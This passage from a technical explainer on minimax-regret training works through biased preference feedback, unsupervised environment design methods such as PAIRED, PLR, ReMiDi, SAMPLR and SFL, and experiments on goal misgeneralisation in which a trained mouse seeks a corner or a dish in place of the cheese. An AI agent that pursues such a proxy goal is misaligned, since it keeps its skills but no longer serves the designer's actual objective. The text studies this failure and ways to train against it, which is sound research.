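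Even with the scale fixed, a policy can have low regret without revealing the true reward. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that a guarantee for one set of options may not hold for another, so it also considers regret over every possible direction of the weights. This regret is half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights, so a regret of 0.005 means they are 0.1 apart.

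### When human feedback may be biased

People who compare answers may consistently favour the worse one. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies this with two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a small set of hard inputs. Suppose 5% of the questions people ask a chatbot are hard. On these, answer A is better in world 1 and answer B is better in world 2. In either world, using the policy for the other world reduces the reward by γ on average.

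Gaikwad proves that, after n comparisons, any learner's worst regret is at least

(γ/4) e^(−nακ),

where α is the share of hard inputs and κ limits how much each comparison on a hard input can reveal. If the split between the two answers is 60–40, κ is about 0.08. With α = 0.05, the bound is 0.17γ after 100 comparisons and 0.004γ after 1,000.

In the set-up as Gaikwad describes it, more comparisons cannot solve the problem, though the bound suggests they might. In world 1, A is the better answer and people prefer the better answer 60% of the time, so they choose A 60% of the time. In world 2, B is the better answer but people prefer the better answer only 40% of the time, so they again choose A 60% of the time. Because the feedback is the same in both worlds, the best a learner can do is toss a coin. Its worst regret is then γ/2 however many comparisons it gets, so the bound is true but far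 too low.

Gaikwad also argues that a learner can find the right policy if it knows which inputs are hard and gathers enough comparisons there. This fails for the same reason. The argument needs people's choices to differ between the worlds:

| Set-up | People choose A in world 1 | People choose A in world 2 | Worst regret with unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60% | 60% | γ/2 |
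| As the argument requires | 60% | 40% | 0 |

In the set-up that the argument requires, people favour the better answer in both worlds, so the feedback is noisy but unbiased. The regret therefore comes from sampling error, which more data can remove. About 230 comparisons on hard questions are enough to bring expected regret down to 1% of γ.

With the biased feedback that Gaikwad describes, both rewards remain feasible. A designer could rule out world 2 by assuming that people are right more often than not, but could not confirm this from the comparisons. Reliably checking the answer to one hard question would be enough to tell the two worlds apart here, because the same answer is better on every hard question. If people were right about some kinds of hard question and wrong about others, the designer would have to check each kind.

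## Two T-mazes an agent cannot tell apart

When an agent learns in simulation, its designers choose which contexts it practises in. One common method is to keep choosing contexts where the agent's regret is high. This can lead to a minimax-regret policy, but it can also stop the agent from learning in contexts where it could still improve.

### Training where regret is highest

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general approach. The designer lists the features that can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses which settings to train on.

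Domain randomisation picks the settings at random, which leads to an average-case policy. A worst-case adversary picks the settings where the agent gets the least reward, which corresponds to maximin. In a maze, the surest way to keep reward low is to wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from a maze that nobody can solve. An adversary that maximises regret has no reason to wall off the goal, because even an agent with a map couldn't reach it, so the regret is zero.

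The agent and this adversary play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The adversary's mixture of contexts is then a least favourable prior, and the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

To calculate regret, one needs the best attainable value in each context, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The adversary builds a maze, both agents attempt it several times, and the estimated regret is

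highest reward of the antagonist − average reward of the main agent.

The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the main agent learns to lower it. If reaching the goal sooner earns more reward, the antagonist earns the most in easy mazes. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main agent can't. As the main agent improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

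Dennis and colleagues prove that the main agent has a minimax-regret policy if the game is at equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. The second condition matters because the game can be at equilibrium when nobody has learned anything. Suppose neither agent can solve any maze and the adversary has walled off the goal. The antagonist gains nothing by learning, because this maze has no solution, and the adversary gains nothing by opening the wall, because the antagonist would still fail. Without the second condition, they prove only that the main agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every context.

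They also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so. The proof also requires every outcome to be either a success or a failure, with a gap between the two that is larger than the range of rewards within either. For example, suppose successes give rewards of 8 to 10 and failures give rewards of 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most 2, while a policy that fails in a solvable context has a regret of at least 6.

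The usual maze reward doesn't meet the condition about the gap. If the agent succeeds, the reward is 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the time limit used, which is between 0.1 and 1. If it fails, the reward is 0. When a maze is so long that even the best route earns only 0.15, failing adds 0.15 regret, which may be less than the regret from taking a slow route through an easier maze.

PAIRED still worked better than the alternatives on mazes the agents had not seen in training. Its agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained against a worst-case adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

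### Replaying and editing contexts

Learning to build useful mazes is hard for the adversary. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) avoids this by generating contexts at random and storing the highest-scoring ones. It then trains the agent on the stored contexts, favouring those with high scores and those it has not used recently. ACCEL also makes small random changes to high-scoring contexts, which may produce slightly harder ones.

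*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) builds on robust PLR, a version of PLR that trains only on the stored contexts. Robust PLR also leads to a minimax-regret policy if training reaches equilibrium.

These methods usually estimate regret from the agent's own experience. One estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better the agent did than it predicted, counting shortfalls as zero. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest reward the agent has earned in a context and subtracts the reward it now expects there.

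### Where learning stops

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that even exact regret can be a poor guide to training. In its main example, an agent walks down the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. The goal is at one end of the crossbar, but the agent can't tell which because the two possible mazes look identical. Reaching the goal earns 1, and turning the wrong way earns −1.

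This is the left-right choice with equal gaps of 2. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 1 in both mazes, and training cannot reduce the worst-case regret below that. Limiting the benchmark to policies that see no more than the agent does would not lower this regret, because a policy that always turns left earns 1 in the left-hand maze without seeing the goal.

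The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. One policy can solve all of them, so regret there could be zero, and it can never exceed 0.9. What the agent sees splits the contexts into cells, as the coloured lamp did earlier, and the overall worst regret is the largest regret in any cell:

| Policy | T-mazes | Ordinary mazes | Overall worst regret |
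|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left, solves every ordinary maze | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tosses a coin, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, solves each ordinary maze half the time | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin, never solves an ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last three are all minimax-regret policies. On the red lamp, a range of probabilities tied for the lowest maximum regret, but here everything the agent could do in the ordinary mazes ties.

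Once the agent turns left or right with equal probability, the adversary maximizes regret by sampling only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The agent then gets no more practice in ordinary mazes, even if it does badly in them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

The harm depends on the size of the irreducible regret. If the T-mazes paid 0.4 and −0.4, their worst regret could fall to 0.4. The adversary would then keep choosing any ordinary maze with a higher regret, but would gain nothing by continuing once the agent failed there in at most 44% of attempts.

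### Solving the game again on the remaining contexts

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, which they call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. One can find a policy that meets it as follows:

1. Solve the ordinary game, and note which contexts the adversary samples at equilibrium.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history it could reach in those contexts.
3. Remove those contexts from the adversary's options and solve the game again, changing the policy only after other histories.
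4. Fix the policy's behaviour in the newly sampled contexts too, and repeat until the adversary has sampled every context.

In the example, the adversary samples the T-mazes in the first round, and the agent learns to toss a coin at the junction. Only ordinary mazes remain in the second round. These look different from the T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them, and the worst regret among them falls to zero. If an ordinary maze began with a corridor identical in appearance to the stem of a T-maze, the agent would have to act there as it had learned to in the T-mazes until it saw a difference.

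Each round leaves regret unchanged in the contexts sampled earlier, because the agent must behave there as it did before. A round also can't raise the worst regret among the remaining contexts, because the agent could always keep its old policy. Beukman and colleagues repeat this argument to prove that the final policy is still a minimax-regret policy for the full set of contexts.

They also prove that, after every history it can reach, the final policy is Bayes-optimal under some belief about the context. That belief is the adversary's mixture from the first round that reaches the history, updated by Bayes' rule. Ordinary minimax regret doesn't guarantee this. The agent that never solves an ordinary maze would not be Bayes-optimal under any belief once it could see that it was in one.

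Minimising the worst regret from scratch after each observation can undo the original guarantee, as it did with the unreliable signal at the fork. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, where the agent bets $100 after a signal that is right 99% of the time, doing so raises the worst regret from $2 to $100. The refinement avoids this because both signals can occur in the contexts sampled in the first round, so the agent's response to them stays fixed.

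Fixing behaviour can also preserve a bad habit. Suppose the left side of each T-maze has a red door and a blue door that lead to the same place. In a third maze that looks identical, the only thing that affects the reward is using the red door, which reduces it by 0.5. An agent that turns left half the time has a regret of 0.25 in the third maze if it uses the red door, and 0 if it uses the blue one. Both policies minimise the worst-case regret across the three mazes, but if the agent learns to use the red door in the first round, it must keep using it.

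Beukman and colleagues suggest extending their method towards leximin regret, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst context, then the third-worst, and so on. This would favour the blue door, even though the agent can't tell the third maze from the T-mazes.

### Testing the refinement

Beukman and colleagues built the ReMiDi algorithm to approximate this procedure. It runs robust PLR with several stores of contexts in turn. In the maze tests, it starts a new store after every 1,000 training rounds, up to four stores. It rejects any context in which the agent's whole history matches a history from an earlier store.

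ReMiDi trains a single neural network throughout, and updates it only on the parts of a history that differ from earlier histories. This preserves the earlier behaviour only approximately, because an update for one history can change what the network does after another.

They compared ReMiDi with robust PLR, using exact regret for both wherever they could calculate it. The simplest test has six contexts and two actions, A and B. The contexts look alike in pairs, and the formula for two actions gives the lowest worst regret for each pair:

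| Contexts that look alike | Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Lowest worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, −0.7 | 0.175 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.7, 0.1 | 0.7, −0.1 | 0.175 |
| 5 and 6 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 |

Ordinary regret-based training soon sampled only contexts 5 and 6. It reached the minimum regret for that pair but not for the other two, while ReMiDi reached it for all three pairs. When every context had its own observation, ordinary training brought regret to zero in every context.

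In the maze test, half of all newly generated contexts were T-mazes. PLR trained almost entirely on these and did poorly on a standard set of ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes after its first store and solved more of that set.

In another test, the adversary could blank out everything the agent saw. PLR then trained almost entirely on blanked-out mazes, but its agent still solved many test mazes when it could see, though fewer than ReMiDi's. Training in one cell can therefore improve a network's performance in another, even when the objective provides no incentive for improvement there.

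The lever test has a much larger irreducible regret. One of 64 levers is correct, and the agent may or may not see which. The correct lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1 when the answer is visible, and 10 and −10 when it is hidden. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden has a regret of 20 × 63/64, or about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is never above 2. Both methods did as well as possible when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi always chose correctly, but PLR failed because it had rarely trained on such cases.

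The last test used four simulated robots. In some contexts they had to walk forward while a disturbance altered their movements. In others they had to choose an action without knowing which was correct, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows their average rewards for walking without disturbances after training:

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
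| PLR with regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| PLR with lowest reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have high irreducible regret, and a hidden choice worth 10,000 easily outweighs anything a robot can earn by walking. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every context. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so the adversary doesn't always find the contexts where regret is highest.

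The theorems cover finite problems and assume that each round reaches equilibrium, though training may not reach it. The full procedure may need as many rounds as there are contexts. It also requires knowing which histories are possible in the contexts already sampled. This was easy to work out in the tests, but may not be in a more complex simulator.

### When the real frequencies are known

Because minimax regret ignores how likely each context is, it can be a poor choice when designers know the real frequency of something the agent can't see.

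Jiang and colleagues test this with an agent that must cross up to eight rooms and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing it gives an average reward of 2.1, while always choosing the banana gives 3.

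The formula for two actions gives the minimax-regret agent a 3/13 probability of choosing the apple. The agent earns about 2.79 on average, slightly less than the best policy. But it would choose the apple with the same probability even if the apple were correct 95% of the time. It would then earn about 1.04, while always choosing the apple would earn 2.85.

Regret-based training did worse than this calculation suggests. PLR, which performed worst of the methods tested, kept changing which fruit was usually correct, and this made learning harder. Random training used the right frequencies but did little to help the agent learn to cross the rooms. Letting PLR choose the rooms while keeping the apple correct 70% of the time worked best.

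That solution is less suitable when a hidden feature affects the whole episode. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a car on a road with black ice, which is rare and invisible. If the adversary chooses icy roads too often, the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather. If the adversary chooses them only as often as they really occur, the car gets little practice on ice.

SAMPLR separates the situations the agent practises from the odds it learns. At each step on a chosen road, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then resamples the ice according to the real frequencies, given what the agent has seen so far. The agent learns from what happens in the second simulator, while the drive continues on the original road. It can therefore practise recovering from a skid without learning to expect ice everywhere.

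Jiang and colleagues trained each method on roads where about 6% of sections had ice on average, then tested it on longer Formula 1 tracks:

| Share of track with ice | Random training | PLR | PLR with real ice frequencies | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

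SAMPLR did better on icy tracks without losing performance at the real frequencies. Ordinary PLR gave the car less ice than random training did, probably because rewards are higher on clear tracks, so mistakes there produce more regret.

Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium SAMPLR's policy is close to Bayes-optimal for the real frequencies of the contexts, even on histories from rare ones. The policy can still have high regret in some contexts. If the goal in the T-mazes were on the left 70% of the time, the policy would always turn left, and its regret would be 2 in the maze with the goal on the right.

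The method needs accurate frequencies and a simulator that can restart from any state. It also assumes that training never drops a real context completely. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail with the T-mazes, because the adversary may sample only those.

### Scoring contexts by what the agent can learn

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, argue for choosing contexts where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If it succeeds with probability p, they score the context by its learnability,

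p(1 − p).

The first factor is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and the second is how much it can still improve. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds.

Rutherford and colleagues first checked whether the usual regret estimates find contexts with high learnability, using a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They collected 2,500 contexts spread evenly over the range of success rates. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it also gave high scores to some contexts the robot had already mastered. Both estimates rely on predictions of future reward, and errors in those predictions may explain the results. Exact regret worked well in the settings where they could calculate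 it.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) typically tries 5,000 random contexts and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It trains on an even mix of these and new random contexts for 50 updates, then repeats the search. SFL beat random training, PLR and ACCEL in four test domains.

Rutherford and colleagues also introduced a stricter test than the usual set of hand-designed mazes. They run a trained agent on 10,000 random but solvable contexts, then rerun it on the small percentage where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first run doesn't distort the result. Since every context is solvable, a low success rate means high regret. The test comes close to measuring worst-case regret, although it averages over a group of bad contexts and can miss rare ones. SFL did best on this test too.

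Learnability and regret can rank contexts very differently:

| Context and current performance | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with no solution | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary maze, never solved | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary maze, solved half the time | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary maze, always solved | 0 | 0 |
| T-maze, agent tosses a coin | 1 | 0.25 |
| Hidden lever, agent guesses at random | 19.7 | 0.015 |

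Learnability would solve the lever problem, which would get a low score because random guessing rarely succeeds there. It would not help with the T-mazes, where random guessing succeeds half the time. That success rate gives them the highest possible learnability, even though the agent has nothing more to learn there. SFL would keep selecting them, but half its training uses random contexts, so the agent would still get some practice in ordinary mazes.

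Learnability also gives no worst-case guarantee. A solvable maze that the agent never solves scores zero, the same as a maze with no solution, so the agent may never train on it again.

### Newer estimates and guarantees

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) studies mazes where the agent sometimes has to find a key and unlock a door. Few random mazes require the key, but those that do are much harder. PLR did extremely poorly here with either of the usual regret estimates. SFL also did poorly, possibly because it uses only whether the agent reached the goal.

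The new estimate is based on opportunities the agent had and then lost. Suppose the agent expects to earn 0.2 at the start and 0.7 once it has the key, but then never opens the door. If the environment is deterministic, the predictions are accurate and later rewards count in full, a policy that fetched the key and then did as well as expected would earn 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.5. Maximum Monte Carlo would miss this regret unless the agent had already solved the maze.

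In practice, the agent may overestimate how well it can do in a maze with no solution. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the maze. As a result, their method, like SFL, can overlook a solvable maze until the agent happens to solve it.

They also train an adversary to build each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, which makes it easier to work out which parts caused the agent's mistakes. Combined with the new estimate, this method did best on the mazes with keys, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger. Training took about four times as long as with PLR. Building the maze during the run also lets the adversary react to the agent's random choices. In a T-maze, it could wait for the agent to turn and then put the goal on the other side, so tossing a coin would no longer help.

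A better estimate of regret doesn't remove the T-maze problem either, because the true regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Beukman and colleagues expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve.

Another weakness of regret-based training is that its guarantees apply only if it reaches equilibrium. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher et al., 2025) presents an algorithm that provably converges in the zero-sum game. It beat earlier methods in two of three test environments.

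The proof requires an objective that is strongly concave on the adversary's side, which roughly means that the adversary always has a single best mixture of contexts. Average regret is linear in that mixture, so the result applies to a modified objective instead. The agent's side is nonconvex, so convergence usually means reaching a policy that no small change would improve, though a much better policy may exist.

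Researchers haven't settled on one score. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges contexts from easier to harder and still uses positive value loss to decide where the agent needs more practice. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) has a language model write new versions of a game as code, and uses learnability to choose which to develop further. Its agents earned 17% more reward on average than those trained with the best earlier method.

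Mitsides and colleagues also reserve 20% of training for the original game. A similar rule would keep the T-mazes from taking up all of training. If a fifth of training always used random contexts, the agent would continue to learn ordinary mazes, but it would learn common kinds much faster than rare ones. Under the refinement, the adversary would instead choose a rare kind as soon as that kind had the highest remaining regret.

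## A mouse that learns to seek the corner instead of the cheese

The agent in the T-mazes could not see which side the goal was on, but an agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when it sees everything it needs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner earns nearly the same average reward as one that always goes to the cheese. The corner-seeking mouse will ignore cheese anywhere else.

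The mouse can see the whole maze, including the cheese, so it can tell the contexts apart. A single policy, taking the shortest route to the cheese, is optimal in all of them, so the irreducible regret is zero. But average training reward is nearly the same whether the mouse seeks the cheese or the corner.

### Two goals that agree in most mazes

The true goal is to reach the cheese, which is what the designer rewards. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which would lead to much the same behaviour in most of training but very different behaviour in some other contexts. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. A mouse that walks efficiently to an empty corner has misgeneralised its goal, whereas one that keeps bumping into walls in an unfamiliar maze has lost its skills. Improving the first mouse's navigation would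 not correct its goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify contexts by whether pursuing the proxy goal can cost the agent any true reward:

- In a non-distinguishing context, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing context, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true value by more than C.

Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. The exceptions are mazes where walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese, since every policy then earns nothing. These terms describe how the goals relate, not what the mouse can see. The mouse can tell any two mazes apart, but it can lose reward by seeking the corner only in a distinguishing maze.

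### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds exactly the best policy. Suppose it finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and that total reward in any maze is between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training mazes that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can then qualify:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every maze and neglects the true goal wherever the two conflict.
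2. In non-distinguishing mazes this policy is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
3. In a distinguishing maze it loses at most 1, because rewards run from 0 to 1.
4. Its average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

If α is no larger than ε, the policy is approximately optimal on average. When α is 1%, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average but can lose up to 1 in a single maze. If a share β of the mazes it later faces are C-distinguishing, it loses more than βC on average across all those later mazes.

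The training signal can be weak. The experiments multiply the reward by 0.999 for each step after the first, so if the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps in every maze, the best policy earns about 0.98. If 1% of mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always seeks the corner loses about 0.0098 on average. A mouse that always finds the cheese but wastes ten steps in every maze loses about the same amount. The two mice therefore have nearly equal average rewards, although the first never reaches the cheese in a distinguishing maze.

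A larger share of distinguishing mazes rules out the worst policies. By the same reasoning as in the card game, a policy within ε of the best average loses at most ε/α on average across the distinguishing mazes, where α is their share of all mazes. With ε = 0.01, that bound is 1 when the share is 1%, which guarantees nothing, but it falls to 0.5 at 2% and 0.1 at 10%.

### A guarantee for every mix of mazes

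Now suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that its average reward is within ε of the best under every distribution over the same contexts:

1. Because the agent sees the context, one policy can act optimally in each. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every context.
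3. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the policy's average regret is at most ε under any distribution.
4. The best policy for that distribution is also optimal in each context, so average regret is exactly the shortfall from the best average reward. That shortfall is at most ε.

Step 1 of the proof requires that the agent observe the context. If the agent had to treat two different mazes alike, the lowest worst-case regret could be well above zero, and step 2 would fail. The equality in step 4 also follows from the agent observing the context.

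With ε = 0.01, the mouse's regret is at most 0.01 in any maze. This rules out the corner-seeking policy, which has a regret of about 0.98 in some mazes. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal or how often distinguishing mazes will occur after training. If the adversary is imperfect but its regret is within δ of the highest available at an approximate equilibrium, the bound becomes ε + δ.

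Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution must have regret of at most ε in each context, since one of those distributions always selects that context. The guarantee is therefore close to a restatement of the objective. The two theorems use the same ε, but coming within 0.01 of the best in every maze is much harder than doing so on average. The practical question is whether training can find such a policy.

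### A weaker bound under partial observation

If the agent sees only part of the context, the policy's loss under a given distribution of contexts is at most

ε + (lowest possible worst-case regret − lowest possible average regret under that distribution).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the amount in brackets the irreducible regret gap. Here they measure regret against policies that see no more than the agent does. The gap is zero if the distribution is as difficult as the least favourable one, and larger if it is easier.

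The T-mazes show how much this can weaken the guarantee. Their lowest worst-case regret is 1, from tossing a coin. With ε = 0, the bounds are:

| Contexts after training | Lowest possible average regret | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both T-mazes, equally often | 1 | 0 |
| Left-hand T-maze 90% of the time, right-hand 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary mazes only | 0 | 1 |

In the second case, the agent really loses 0.8, because always turning left earns 0.8 on average and tossing a coin earns 0. In the third, the bound guarantees nothing, since the agent can never earn more than 0.9 in those mazes. This is the stalled learning of the previous section, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues propose can address it. It would help with the ordinary mazes but not with the uneven mix of T-mazes, where the agent would have to know that the goal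 is usually on the left to do better.

### Three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three environments, each with mazes on a 13 × 13 grid:

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing mazes | Distinguishing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
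| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses up a key each time it opens a chest. Collecting every key is a good way to open many chests when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, a mouse that still tries to collect every key makes long detours for keys it can't use. The classification is only approximate here, because the best order for collecting things depends on the layout.

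The experiments varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing mazes. Domain randomisation represented average-case training, while robust PLR and ACCEL, which replay high-regret mazes, represented minimax-regret training.

They ran robust PLR and ACCEL with each of two regret estimates. The first, max-latest, is a version of maximum Monte Carlo that compares the agent's highest reward in a maze with its current average there. The second, oracle-latest, instead uses the best attainable reward, calculated by a separate program. That program finds the shortest path in the cheese environments, and in Keys and Chests it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

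Domain randomisation failed in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training mazes were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well in non-distinguishing mazes, but in distinguishing ones they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

The regret-based methods usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them learned the true goal when the share was 1%, and some did so with smaller shares. ACCEL with oracle-latest was robust in all three environments at every positive share, down to one maze in 100,000. At that share, 200 million steps of domain randomisation in either cheese environment would include only about 16 distinguishing mazes. ACCEL can fill its store with copies of the few it finds, altered by moving walls or the mouse's starting point.

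Some of this advantage comes from extra computation. The regret-based methods took about twice as long in the cheese environments, because they also had to run the agent in new mazes to score those mazes. Longer training did help domain randomisation in Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, where it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. But with smaller shares, it did worse even after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

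### When the regret estimate is wrong

Every regret-based method did worse as distinguishing mazes became rarer, and robust PLR with max-latest was the least robust overall. PLR can replay a distinguishing maze only after the random generator has produced one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls fixed and moved the cheese around the maze, even some successful agents reached it in most positions but missed it in others.

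The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with max-latest did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate depends on the agent having done well in a maze at least once, and that rarely happens by chance when there are only three chests. For example, suppose two mazes each allow the mouse to open three chests:

| Maze | Chests opened on average | Most ever opened | Estimated regret | True regret |
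|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These illustrative figures ignore the small penalty for taking longer. The adversary would choose the first maze, although the mouse has more to learn in the second. ACCEL makes this worse by creating more mazes like the ones it wrongly scores highly. In the experiments, max-latest increased the share of distinguishing mazes in the other environments but not in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL was affected more than PLR. ACCEL worked well with oracle-latest, so the main problem was the estimate, not the objective.

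Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that counts missed opportunities. It might help here, but they did not test whether it prevents an agent from valuing keys for their own sake.

### Why maximin also fails

An adversary that minimises reward can wall off the goal, as in the earlier mazes, which gives every policy a worst-case reward of zero. The corner-seeking policy is therefore a maximin policy, and so is standing still. A corner-seeking mouse also earns nothing in many distinguishing mazes, but the adversary can reduce its reward to zero without using them.

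Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that once a policy earns the highest reward possible in the worst context, maximin does not favor policies that earn more elsewhere. How much reward a maximin policy can forgo elsewhere therefore depends on how bad the worst context is. If every maze had a path to the cheese, the best attainable reward in each would be at least 0.88, since no shortest path on this grid is longer than 128 steps. A maximin policy would then have to earn at least 0.88 everywhere, which the corner-seeking mouse does not.

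Removing the impossible mazes might still not be enough in practice. A mouse that has not yet learned to find cheese earns no reward in many solvable mazes, and training only on those mazes gives it no successes to learn from.

In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the maximin adversary's store were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in non-distinguishing mazes. Maximin training also failed in Keys and Chests. These agents never became skilled enough to pursue any goal well, so their failure was broader than goal misgeneralisation.

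### Which goal the agent learns

The average-case theorem shows that training may find a policy that pursues the proxy goal, but not that it will. A cheese-seeking policy always has at least as high an average reward. Which one the agent learns depends partly on which policies the training process favours.

The dish experiment is direct evidence of this. The mouse receives each maze as a stack of grids, one for each kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six identical grids for the dish and only one for the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn from. When they used one grid for each, domain randomisation was fairly robust even with few distinguishing mazes. Adding grids for the dish made domain randomisation much more likely to fail, although the rewards and the mix of mazes stayed the same. The extra grids affected the regret-based methods much less.

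The mouse may also learn to seek the corner because that policy is simpler. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. In their main example, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to go up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then learned to pass through the cheese if it lay on the way to the corner, and only later to go straight to the cheese, so stopping training early would have left it seeking the corner. Each change reduced average regret and increased a measure of the policy's complexity, which averaged about 28, 126 and 329 for the three successive policies over 25 runs.

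They explain these stages with an idealised model in which learning trades off regret against complexity. The model switches from a simple policy to a more complex one with lower regret when the amount of experience n satisfies

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

A corner-seeking mouse has regret only in distinguishing mazes, so the difference in average regret is proportional to their share. If these mazes become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, n must grow somewhat more than tenfold. This fits the dish results, where longer training helped domain randomisation at a share of 0.1% but had little effect at smaller shares. It is still unclear how closely real training follows the model. Elliott and colleagues used average regret throughout, so they did not test whether an adversary would shorten the early stages.

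### When training includes no distinguishing contexts

The minimax-regret guarantee covers only contexts the adversary can choose. If none of these is distinguishing, the corner-seeking policy has zero regret in all of them, so it is also a minimax-regret policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma for this case. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal, provided that the process may produce any capable agent that is optimal in training.

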